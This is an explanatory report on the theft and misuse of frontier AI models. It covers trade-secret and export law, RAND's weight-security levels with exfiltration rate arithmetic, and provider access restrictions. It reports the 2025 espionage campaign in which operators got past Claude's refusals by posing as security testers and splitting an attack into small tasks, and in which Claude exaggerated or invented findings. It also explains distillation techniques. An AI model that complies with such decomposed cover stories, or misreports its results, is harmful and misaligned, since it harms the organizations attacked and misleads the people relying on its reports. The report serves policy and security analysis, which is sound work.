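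Prosecutors had told the jury that Ding stole the secrets between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies dated from September 2023 and later. At a hearing in June, Chhabria said it was "very hard" to infer Ding's intent in April from what he did in the fall. Prosecutors answered that Ding had planned all along to make his company succeed by partnering with the Chinese government. They also argued that his download of the files to a personal computer in December 2023 was part of the same crime. Chhabria replied that they had never presented the December download to the jury as a theft.

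MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Judge Chhabria's conclusion that the evidence "merely suggested" that Ding had, by late 2023, "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Chhabria also found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties or that Ding meant to give the secrets to any official.

If other courts follow this ruling, section 1831 will be hard to use against an engineer who copies files first and looks for a state customer later. However, part of the problem was how prosecutors argued this case, and Ding's lawyer told the judge that the government "could have cured it with a few sentences." The section also covers someone who possesses or passes on a secret knowing it is stolen, so prosecutors could perhaps have built the charges around Ding's later conduct.

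On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay about $189,000 in restitution and a fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives the fine as $2,500, but Business Today gives it as $25,000. By October both sides had appealed. The Justice Department wants the espionage convictions restored, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is challenging his theft conviction.

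The sentence seems a weak deterrent for someone who expects to sell a frontier model's weights for a large sum, though a judge might punish such a theft more severely. Chhabria called Ding's conduct "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The defense argued at trial that Ding never used the files, passed them on or tried to sell them.

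### Hacking law and civil suits

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, section 1030 of Title 18, punishes people who obtain information from a computer without authorization or by exceeding their authorized access. It applies more readily to an outside hacker than to an employee. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person exceeds authorized access by entering parts of a system that are off limits to him, not by misusing information he is entitled to obtain. An engineer who copies files his job lets him open might therefore not violate this part of the statute, whatever he plans to do with them. Using a colleague's password to reach a model's weights probably would violate it.

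Since 2016 the owner has also been able to sue under section 1836. A court can order the defendant to stop using the secret and award damages, and in extraordinary circumstances it can order the stolen material seized before the defendant hears of the case. A civil plaintiff needs less proof than a prosecutor and need not show a link to a foreign state. But an injunction has little effect once someone who can ignore the court has a copy.

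The same difficulty limits criminal law. Section 1837 extends the Economic Espionage Act to conduct abroad if the offender is American or if an act furthering the crime took place in the United States. This gives prosecutors jurisdiction over many foreign recipients but no means of arresting them. Foley's *What Every Multinational Should Know About… The First Use of Economic Sanctions* says that lawsuits and prosecutions often fall short when the thief or the beneficiary is overseas.

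American courts can convict a Chinese company in a trade-secrets case, but it may take many years. Two cases against Chinese companies had opposite results in 2026. In July the Justice Department dropped its 15-year-old espionage case against the state-owned Pangang Group, which it had accused of stealing DuPont's process for making a white pigment. Law360's *DOJ Drops Trade Secrets Case Against DuPont Rival Mid-Trial* reports that the trial was only a few days old. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* explains that the dismissal was with prejudice, so prosecutors cannot bring the same charges again. In November the department won a trade-secrets verdict against the telecommunications company Huawei, but Sexton (2026), in *DOJ Gets a Symbolic Win Against Huawei and Chinese Theft*, considers the win largely symbolic.

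Sanctions are faster because they do not require a trial. The U.S. *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* authorizes sanctions against foreign persons involved in significant theft of American trade secrets. The government first used the law in February 2026, against a Russian broker and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

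On October 19 the State Department applied the law to Zhisuan, the startup incubator MiraclePlus and three entities linked to MiraclePlus, which had given Zhisuan seed money in exchange for shares. The law covers those who benefit from a theft as well as those who commit it, and it does not require proof that anyone meant to help the Chinese state. The department could therefore act even though the espionage counts had failed two months earlier. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that Americans may no longer invest in the five entities or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. This could hurt an incubator that wants American capital, but it would matter less to a company with Chinese state funding.

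### When a thief violates the EAR

A thief who sends controlled technology abroad without a required license violates the EAR as well as trade-secret law. The definition of an export in section 734.13 does not depend on whether the sender owns the item. Under section 734.15(b), a thief also violates the EAR by releasing technology to himself or someone else without a required license.

Under ECRA (50 U.S.C. § 4819), a willful export violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The maximum prison term is longer than the one for economic espionage. Prosecutors must prove that the technology needed a license and that the defendant knew his conduct was unlawful, but they don't have to prove that he intended to benefit a foreign government.

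Ding's case shows why such a charge may still be hard to bring. Exporting some of the chip designs to China may have required a license, but he was already allowed to see the files at work, so copying them to his own account probably released nothing new to him. The upload was an export only if it sent the data out of the country. Taking the files to Beijing on a laptop would have been an export even if he showed them to nobody, but the FBI searched his home before he could leave. Section 764.2 also prohibits attempts and conspiracies, but prosecutors would have had to prove what he planned to do with the files.

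### The robbed company and later buyers

A company whose employee steals its files and secretly sends them abroad is generally not an exporter as section 772.1 defines the term, because the company did not decide to send them. BIS took the same view of hacked databases in its 2016 rule. The EAR also do not require the company to report the theft, since disclosure of violations under section 764.5 is voluntary.

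If the company let a foreign employee see controlled technology in the ordinary course of work before the theft, it may itself have made a deemed export under section 734.13(a)(2) without the required license. A company can also be liable under section 764.2 if it helped with the unlawful export or knew of it and took part.

Liability can extend to anyone who handles the technology later. General Prohibition Ten, in section 736.2(b)(10), and the parallel section 764.2(e) forbid a person to buy, store, use, sell, transfer or finance an item subject to the EAR while knowing that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. If they know that chip designs were smuggled, a Chinese startup that trains its engineers on them, an investor who pays for the work and a cloud company that stores the files could all violate American law, even if none of them dealt with the thief.

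This chain of liability starts with an export violation. If a thief sends EAR99 weights to an ordinary commercial buyer in Shanghai, the export may have needed no license, in which case General Prohibition Ten would not apply to the buyer. Both offenses under the Economic Espionage Act cover someone who receives or buys a trade secret knowing that it is stolen, if that person also has the required intent, and neither depends on how BIS classifies the item. For the theft of closed model weights, trade-secret law currently reaches further than export law, although American authorities can enforce either one only against people and assets within their reach.

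## Theft by a state: the RAND study of how weights could be stolen

American courts can do little to deter a foreign intelligence service, so the main obstacle to it stealing a closed model is the developer's own security. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the research organization RAND, set out how strong that security would have to be, and developers and their critics have used its terms since.

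RAND interviewed 32 people, including national security officials, security specialists, and current and former staff of frontier AI companies. It used these interviews and published records of past attacks to compile a list of 38 routes by which someone might reach a model's weights. RAND generally included a route only if there was evidence that someone had used it successfully. It also included some routes that most of the experts who commented thought likely to emerge, and a few that several experts knew from non-public cases.

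The experts then rated how feasible each route was for five classes of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. They were asked to imagine an average technology company with only basic protections, and to count an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights. The scores therefore don't give the chance that a state could steal a particular AI developer's weights. Each score also covers only one operation, while a state can try many times. If each of 20 independent operations had a 10 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent.

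### Nine families of routes

RAND grouped the routes into nine families. Four are familiar from ordinary computer crime. They are running unauthorized code on the company's machines, misusing employees' credentials, breaking the system that controls access, and bypassing that system by taking a less protected copy stored elsewhere. The other five are attacks specific to AI systems, interception of data from guarded networks, physical intrusion, compromise of suppliers, and the recruitment or coercion of people with access. RAND counts distillation among the AI-specific routes, though it produces an imitation of the model rather than the original weights.

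A company that defends well against one family of attacks can still lose its weights through another. Excellent software security, for example, does not stop an attacker from bribing an engineer. Eight of the 38 routes were probably infeasible for the three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for states, so a company that plans only for criminals might never consider them.

The experts mostly agreed about digital attacks and weaker attackers. They disagreed much more about physical access, suppliers and human agents, where there is less public evidence and states probably have their greatest advantage. They did generally agree that insiders are a serious risk.

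### Five attackers and five security levels

RAND defined a security level (SL) for each class of attacker. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to withstand | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside testing of defenses |
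| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees | A few central copies, which even authorized staff cannot freely read |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Physically separate storage, output limits built into hardware |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers of defense |

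The same intelligence agency can appear in both of the last two rows. According to RAND, the top states can run more than 100 SL4-class operations a year but give only a handful their full resources. The security level a developer needs therefore depends partly on how badly a foreign government wants the developer's model, which the developer can only guess.

RAND is also less confident about the top level, SL5. It says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the relevant attacks, but an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable and expected that reaching it would take help from the national security community.

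The RAND study's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. SL4 and SL5 are therefore best read as informed guesses.

### One copy and a slow connection

Stealing a model's weights means copying them, which leaves the original in place, so the company has nothing missing to alert it, as it would if a shipment of chips were stolen. Unlike someone who steals chips, the thief needs to steal only once, because he can then make as many copies as he likes. He also avoids the cost of training, which RAND put at a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

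A thief still needs chips to run the model. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) notes that the Chinese developer Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI accelerators for its open model Kimi K3. That would stop most lone hackers but hardly a government. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a rival country could erase "potentially years of technological advantage" by stealing the weights.

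The size of the file makes the weights harder to steal. An engineer can memorize a model's architecture, but not a trillion numbers. RAND noted in 2024 that some frontier models already took up a terabyte (a million megabytes) or more. The time needed to copy a file out over a network is its size divided by the rate at which data can leave. At 10 gigabits per second, a fast but unremarkable connection for a data center, a terabyte takes 800 seconds, or just over 13 minutes. At 400 kilobytes an hour, which RAND gives as an example of a limit for an SL3 research server, it would take 2.5 million hours, or about 285 years.

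However, a thief may not need the whole file. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, and versions cut down to 4 bits still perform decently at a quarter of the size. RAND adds that part of a model, perhaps 25 percent, might be enough to provide dangerous abilities if the model consists of many specialized "experts". If both reductions applied, the thief would need a sixteenth of the original terabyte, or about 63 gigabytes. RAND advises developers to assume that the effective size is at least ten times smaller than the actual size. A tenfold reduction would shorten the 285 years to about 29.

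At SL4, RAND would limit all continuous output from the protected site, for example to 5 percent of the weights' size per year, or 50 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model. At that rate, a thief would need 20 years to remove the full file, two years to remove a tenth of it, and about 15 months to remove the 63-gigabyte version. Google took about 19 months to notice Linwei Ding's copying, so a thief taking the 63-gigabyte version might finish before being caught. SL4 also calls for much closer monitoring than Google's, and the limit mainly gives that monitoring more time to detect a theft.

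The limit on total data removed matters more than the limit on each person. RAND suggests that approved researchers could have perhaps 50 accounts, each with a monthly quota of one gigabyte. At that rate, one researcher would need more than eight years to remove 100 gigabytes, but an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need two months, unless an overall cap stopped the transfer sooner.

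An output cap strict enough to hinder theft of the weights could also make the model hard to sell. Fifty gigabytes a year is about 1.6 kilobytes a second, or roughly 400 tokens (word fragments) at four bytes each. If each customer received 40 tokens a second, the site could serve ten at once. Compressing the text would raise that number several times, but not enough for a commercial service. The developer could open more protected sites, but each would hold another copy of the weights to guard. This may be why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about output limits, which some considered very useful and others both ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

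Network limits also don't stop a person from carrying the file out, since a terabyte fits on a drive smaller than a phone. RAND's SL4 therefore bans phones, laptops and storage devices from the area around the weights. If much smaller models become dangerous, limits on output may no longer be practical, because at 50 gigabytes a year a thief could copy out a 20-gigabyte model in under five months.

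### What developers promise

Security varies between companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers had committed to protecting their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others had made no public security commitments. Lisa Thiergart, a specialist in securing AI data centers, estimated in a talk, *Security*, that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that a few very advanced ones might have begun some SL4 work. Companies don't publish this information, so the estimate is her own judgment. If she is right, most developers have defenses designed for criminals and disloyal employees, and a determined state would have a good chance of stealing their weights.

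Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" across the industry for models with either of two capabilities. The first is replacing the rare specialists needed to design new biological or chemical weapons, and the second is automating or dramatically speeding up the work of top research teams. Anthropic says it cannot commit to this industry-wide standard unilaterally. It plans to maintain or improve its existing protections, known as ASL-3, and to complete "moonshot R&D for security" projects aimed at the best-resourced attackers.

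Anthropic's earlier written policy was stricter. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic now argues that some of those commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind.

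This argument has some merit in the case of theft. A state that wants a frontier model can choose among several developers, so costly defenses at one company achieve less if a similar model is easy to steal from a rival. But every developer could use the same reasoning as an excuse to wait for the others, and a model stolen from the leading company would still be worth more than one stolen from a company that is behind.

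It is also unclear when the SL4 recommendation would start to apply. According to a review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on the blog ai.rud.is (2026), the company still rated the risks from automated research and from novel weapons as "low", though it was less sure than before about the first and substantially uncertain about the second. Offensive hacking has no threshold of its own in the policy, even though, according to the review, it drove more of the changes in the report than anything else, including in the appendix on weight security.

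Other pledges are vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to adopt measures based on RAND's study "if and when" its models prove proficient in certain dangerous areas. The measures would make theft "extremely difficult for non-state actors, and eventually state-level actors". The evaluation scored this pledge zero on one criterion because it set no quantitative thresholds. Its timing seems a bigger problem, since RAND warned that some of the stronger protections could take years to build. A company that waits for evidence of danger could spend years guarding a dangerous model with defenses meant for a weaker one.

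Work on SL5, the highest security level, has moved beyond RAND's outline. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of a standard that data centers could follow. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a purpose-built facility for running trained models at SL5, with strictly separated systems and hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. Its operators would have to accept limited connectivity and fixed software, which might suit a government agency with a few sensitive uses but would be a poor fit for a company that constantly updates its products and serves the public.

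A standard or design does not ensure that anyone follows it. In another study, RAND examined how the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors enforce security rules, and identified verification and enforcement as essential, along with capable institutions and clear requirements.

### Leaks, break-ins and unauthorized use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and no confirmed case appears to have come to light since. By RAND's count, however, the weights of at least one leading model, and arguably a second, had leaked irretrievably by 2024. RAND cited press reports that a language model from Meta leaked in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Meta had already given its weights to selected researchers, and neither leak is known to have involved a state.

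Intruders have also broken into AI companies' systems without, as far as is known, taking weights. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) cites a New York Times report that someone broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and took details about the design of its technology. OpenAI had told its staff and board but not the public, and had not confirmed the breach when ITPro published the article. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also mentions an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems.

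In April 2026 a small group in a private online chat reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a cybersecurity model that Anthropic had restricted to selected users, on the day the company announced it. Bloomberg first reported the access after the group gave it screenshots and a live demonstration. The Next Web reports that the group apparently guessed the model's web address from Anthropic's naming habits. Fortune (2026) adds that the group got in partly because one member worked for an outside contractor. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a supplier's systems. On these accounts the group used the model without permission but did not obtain its weights, so Anthropic could still cut it off. The episode suggests that a supplier can be a weak point even for a model that its developer considers too dangerous to release.

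American officials have spoken more openly about copying than about stolen weights. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six China-based AI firms of distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). This is weak evidence that the firms did not have the weights of the models they were copying, since a firm that did would have little reason to query the models on an industrial scale. It provides almost no evidence about what Chinese intelligence agencies have, because an agency might not share a stolen model with commercial firms.

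The lack of public cases is also limited evidence. Thieves probably haven't often stolen frontier weights and published them, because people would have noticed. But a state that stole weights for its own use would have every reason to keep quiet, to protect its way in and avoid retaliation. Many national security experts told RAND that most of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public, and intrusions by such groups typically go undiscovered for years. The victim may also know and say nothing publicly, as OpenAI did for more than a year after its 2023 breach.

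A foreign model whose behavior closely resembled an American model's would not prove theft of the American model's weights, since distillation can produce the same resemblance. Better evidence would have to come from the developer's own records, such as logs of data leaving its network, or from spies who found the copy.

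## Foreign use of hosted models: company bans and the 2025 espionage campaign run with Claude

A foreigner who wants to use an American model can often open an account, which is much easier than stealing the weights. Until 2026 the provider generally decided whether to allow users in China or Russia. BIS did not treat cloud use of software as an export, so apart from sanctions and a few rules on weapons and military intelligence, access depended on the companies' terms of service. The government's main attempt to take over that decision was its June 2026 order against foreign access to two Anthropic models.

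### Location and ownership

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all limit their services to certain places. OpenAI publishes a list of countries where it supports its API and treats everywhere else as unsupported. The list includes Afghanistan, which is in Country Group D:5, so OpenAI evidently doesn't just copy the government's lists.

OpenAI blocked access from China in July 2024. According to The Star's *China is spending billions to become an AI superpower* (2025), Chinese programmers "shrugged" and relied on open models, at first mostly Meta's. A ban based on location also still let Chinese companies buy access through subsidiaries in other countries.

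Anthropic tried to close this gap in September 2025. It already excluded companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, as Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) notes. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to organizations controlled from unsupported regions through ownership, wherever they operate. The ban now covers any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions.

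Under this rule, a Singapore company cannot use Claude if a Beijing company owns 60 percent of it, even through a holding company in a third country. Majority ownership is only one example of control, so a smaller stake with unusual voting rights might also count. The ban applies to organizations, so it does not by itself exclude a Chinese citizen who works for a French company in Paris. According to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*, the ban also affects customers who use Claude through other companies' cloud services.

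Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, even if their staff abroad object. It also feared that these companies' subsidiaries would use Claude for work that ended up serving the Chinese military, or would train their own models on its outputs.

OpenAI and Google did not adopt the same rule. In July 2026 both confirmed to the Financial Times that they were supplying AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Constantin's *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (2026) notes that all three parent companies are on the Pentagon's "1260H" list of firms it accuses of ties to the Chinese military. The Pentagon had named Alibaba and Baidu a month earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon accuses Alibaba, Baidu and BYD of aiding China’s military* (2026).

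The sales were legal. The 1260H list mainly restricts Pentagon purchasing and, unlike the Entity List, does not create a license requirement. Entity List restrictions apply to the supply of items, so under BIS's 2014 reasoning, even they would not clearly stop a listed company from using a model that stays on an American server.

According to InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026), OpenAI said it did not offer direct access in China but allowed Chinese-owned companies to use its products in places where it could monitor compliance and detect distillation. Google said that its products were available in Hong Kong and Singapore under terms that forbid distillation, and that geographic limits alone were too easy to get around.

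OpenAI's approach has some merit, since a provider can more easily watch a customer that signs up under its own name than one that hides behind a reseller. But it relies on the provider noticing misuse in time. OpenAI had suspended Alibaba-affiliated users' API access in June on suspicion of distillation, and OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups* reports that the company disclosed this only after the Financial Times contacted it. Anthropic's rule is stricter, but Anthropic later accused Alibaba-affiliated operators of reaching Claude anyway through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

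### How providers check their customers

A provider can automatically check where a connection seems to come from. OpenAI's check catches some legitimate customers. Its *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns that people may have trouble logging in while traveling in an unsupported country and may see errors after they return home. OpenAI also blocks customers who use payment methods from outside its supported countries. Both checks rely on apparent location, which a person can disguise by using a connection and a payment card from a supported country.

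Identity checks are more thorough but cost more and inconvenience honest users. Anthropic uses them selectively. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that the company's systems can require users to verify their identity when there are signs of resale or of use from unsupported countries such as China, Russia and Iran. Anthropic bans accounts that fail. The checks are only as reliable as the documents they use, and the same report describes a criminal group that defeated identity checks on other companies' websites to create verified accounts in bulk.

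Ownership is probably the hardest thing to verify. A passport shows that a director exists, but not who controls the company, and a provider with very many business customers cannot investigate each one. Anthropic says that the Chinese AI developer MiniMax set up a shell company that had no obvious links to MiniMax and sold access to American models.

Resellers weaken all these checks because the provider deals with the reseller and may never learn who sent a prompt. Some are ordinary businesses that combine several companies' models in one service. Others run large pools of accounts in false names or with stolen payment cards, and serve customers in countries that the provider excludes. OpenAI's latest *Usage policies* (2026), effective November 20, require any service that gives third parties direct access to its models to get approval first. An application that only uses a model to power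 its own features doesn't need approval. The requirement should help with resellers that want to operate legally, but probably not with fraudulent ones, which were already breaking the rules.

Cloud marketplaces add a complication because the same model may be available through several products with different limits. Google, for example, offers the Gemini API directly only in certain countries, but tells people elsewhere that they can try it through Vertex AI, its cloud service. When a cloud company sells another company's model, the developer depends on the cloud company to know who the customers are.

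A thief can avoid opening an account by stealing an API key, the code that identifies a paying customer's program. The provider then sees a known customer in an approved country, and the bill goes to the victim. Anthropic found that criminals continually search public code, mobile apps and websites for keys that customers exposed by accident. None of the cases in its report involved a breach of Anthropic's own systems.

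### The campaign of September 2025

Less than two weeks after announcing its ownership rule, Anthropic detected a hacking operation by a customer the rule should have kept out. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organizations in several countries, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into "a handful" of them.

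The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can run commands as well as write them. A person chose each target. The group's own software then divided the attack into small technical tasks and gave them to many copies of Claude working in parallel. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with attacks, but the operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms that were testing clients' defenses. Each task looked harmless by itself and did not reveal the larger purpose.

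Claude mapped the targets' networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and tried stolen passwords on other machines. It also sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence. People stepped in to approve the main decisions, such as whether to move from exploration to attack and which data to take.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one example, finding and exploiting a weakness took Claude one to four hours and the human operator two to ten minutes. In another, copying a database took Claude two to six hours and the operator five to 20 minutes. The operator therefore supplied at most about a seventh of the working time in each. However, time is a crude measure of contribution, since a few minutes spent choosing a target may matter more than hours of scanning.

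The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. At the peak of the campaign, the group sent thousands of requests, several per second, which is far faster than a person could type them. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims and the authorities. The report does not explain how a group from a country that Anthropic doesn't serve had obtained the accounts.

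### How far to believe the report

Anthropic was the only source for most of these facts. Its report did not name the victims, set out the evidence for blaming the Chinese state or explain how it calculated the 80 to 90 percent figure. It also left out indicators of compromise, the internet addresses and file signatures that defenders use to look for the same attacker. Some outside security researchers criticized this omission and doubted that the attack had been as autonomous as Anthropic said. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the story, since the report recommended using AI for cyber defense.

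Some details in the report make the campaign look less impressive. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. For instance, it presented public information as a discovery and reported passwords that did not work. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The group also relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source hacking tools, so Claude probably contributed mainly speed and labor rather than new techniques.

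The basic account still seems credible. Anthropic had little to gain from admitting that a foreign state had used its product to break into companies and government agencies, and it could see the prompts and commands directly. The attribution and the exact share of the work that Claude did are less certain.

### Later cases

Anthropic's September 2026 report, which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, makes a high degree of automation easier to believe. It describes a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. When security software detected the group's malware, AI agents modified and rebuilt it until the software no longer detected it. The group also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. This time Anthropic published indicators of compromise. It linked the group to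 Midnight Blizzard, which the US government attributes to Russia's foreign intelligence service, and noted that Microsoft had independently described one of the group's methods in July.

A second operation, by Chinese-speaking users who probably lived in Changsha, targeted about 50 organizations. Two of the operators were undergraduates. In a single month, one of their automated workflows found more than a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment. Anthropic calls the operation espionage but does not name a government agency behind it.

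A French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys. The activist tracked 42 targets, including political parties and media organizations, and got into at least 14 of them. A ban based on the user's country or employer would not have helped, because the activist's requests were mixed with those of the keys' real owners.

Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarizes a study by Anthropic of 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 67 percent of them had used AI to write malware. The study covers only the accounts Anthropic caught, so it doesn't show how many others escaped notice.

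Every misuse case in the September report, except one distillation case, involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. The stronger Fable and Mythos models had tighter safeguards, and the general public could not use Mythos. This is some evidence that restrictions on the best models work, though undetected misuse would not appear in the report.

### An account instead of a copy

GTG-1002 needed accounts, a few skilled people and some software, but not Claude's weights or the chips to run them. RAND's security measures for weights would not have stopped the group, because Claude was responding to what looked like ordinary customers. ECCN 4E091 would not have applied either, because it did not cover API access.

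Anthropic could cut the group off because it never had the model's weights. But some of the intrusions had already succeeded by then, and closing an account does not recover stolen data. A banned group can also try again under other names or switch to an open-weight model.

### What a provider may not knowingly do

Treasury Department sanctions cover services, so they apply to hosted models more easily than the EAR does. An American company generally may not serve anyone on the Treasury's list of blocked persons, or any company at least half owned by blocked persons. It also generally may not serve customers in Cuba, Iran or North Korea, with exceptions such as some personal communication tools in Iran. The government can impose civil penalties even if the company did not know whom it was serving, but a criminal conviction requires a willful violation.

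Providers pass these limits on to their customers. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause in OpenAI's January 2026 terms that prohibits using its services "in or for the benefit of" embargoed countries. China is not under an embargo of this kind, so sanctions forbid service only to particular Chinese parties. The restrictions on Russia are broader. In 2024, for example, the Treasury barred Americans from providing anyone there with certain IT consulting and cloud services for business software.

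Section 744.6 of the EAR fits the espionage cases fairly well. In 2021 BIS extended this rule, the weapons rule discussed in its 2009 cloud opinion, to cover support for military intelligence in China, Russia and several other countries. "Support" includes performing a service the provider knows may help military intelligence, so a provider would need a license to knowingly keep an account open for a Chinese military intelligence unit.

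But the rule defines military intelligence as the intelligence organizations of a country's armed forces. Civilian services, such as China's Ministry of State Security, conduct much of the espionage against American companies but seem to fall outside that definition. The separate rule on military end uses, section 744.21, covers exports, reexports and transfers of items. If BIS's 2014 opinion still holds, an ordinary Chinese army unit could perhaps use a hosted model without the provider violating that rule.

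OpenAI's policy is stricter, since it forbids any national security or intelligence use without the company's approval. But a spy posing as a security consultant will not ask for approval, and a provider that believes the story probably lacks the knowledge that section 744.6 requires.

A provider may also serve users indirectly, through another company that forwards their requests. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that a person probably affiliated with the Chinese military had used Claude to analyze surveillance footage of one individual. The user thought the answers came from Kimi, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot, but Moonshot was secretly forwarding requests to Claude. Another Chinese developer, DeepSeek, had forwarded requests involving data from a Russian agency associated with the defense ministry. Anthropic could hardly have known about these users before it investigated. If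 it had kept serving the accounts after learning that they were relaying work for military intelligence, it would have had much more difficulty claiming ignorance.

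## Copying a hosted model through its answers: the distillation campaigns of 2026

Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their customers' requests to Claude and, according to Anthropic, saved some of its answers to train their own models. Training a model on another model's answers is called distillation, and in 2026 American companies and officials accused Chinese developers of doing this on a huge scale.

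Distillation is also a routine and legitimate technique. Developers use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own large models, for example. The dispute is about distillation without permission, the fake accounts used for it, and how much the copiers gained.

### Learning from probabilities

Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Someone who holds the model's weights can read all these probabilities. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, then at Google, published the best-known method of using such probabilities to train a "student" model to imitate a "teacher".

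Their method softens the teacher's probabilities with a number called the temperature, T. If zᵢ is the teacher's score for token i, the softened probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

At T = 1 these are the teacher's ordinary probabilities, and a higher T makes them more even. Suppose the teacher is completing "The capital of Australia is" and gives Canberra 90 percent, Sydney 8 percent and Melbourne 2 percent. At T = 2 the figures become about 69, 21 and 10 percent. Each example gives the student more information than a textbook's single answer, Canberra, because it also shows which wrong answers the teacher assigns higher probabilities.

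The student calculates its own softened probabilities, qᵢ, and training adjusts its weights to reduce

loss = (1 − λ) × (−log q*) + λ × T² × (−Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ)

Here q* is the probability the student assigns to the correct token at T = 1, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the student learns from the teacher. The sum over all tokens is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Softening weakens the teacher's effect on the student's weights, and the factor T² compensates.

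### Learning from text alone

An API customer usually sees only the tokens that the model chose. The copier can still train a student to predict the teacher's text, just as it would train on text by people:

loss = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

In this formula, yₜ is the t-th token of the teacher's answer, and q is the probability the student gave it after seeing the prompt and the earlier tokens. Each answer is one sample from the teacher's probabilities, so a copier would need to ask about Australia's capital about 50 times, on average, to see "Melbourne" once. With enough samples, this loss teaches the student the same thing as the teacher's full probabilities at T = 1, so the copier can make up for not seeing those probabilities by sending more queries. Training on text also has the practical advantage that the two models need not share a vocabulary.

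A campaign starts with prompts that require a valuable skill, such as using other programs to fix software. The copier collects the hosted model's answers, discards the bad ones and trains its own model on the rest. The hosted model can also be used to grade answers from the copier's model. Those grades then guide reinforcement learning, in which the copier's model generates many answers and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely.

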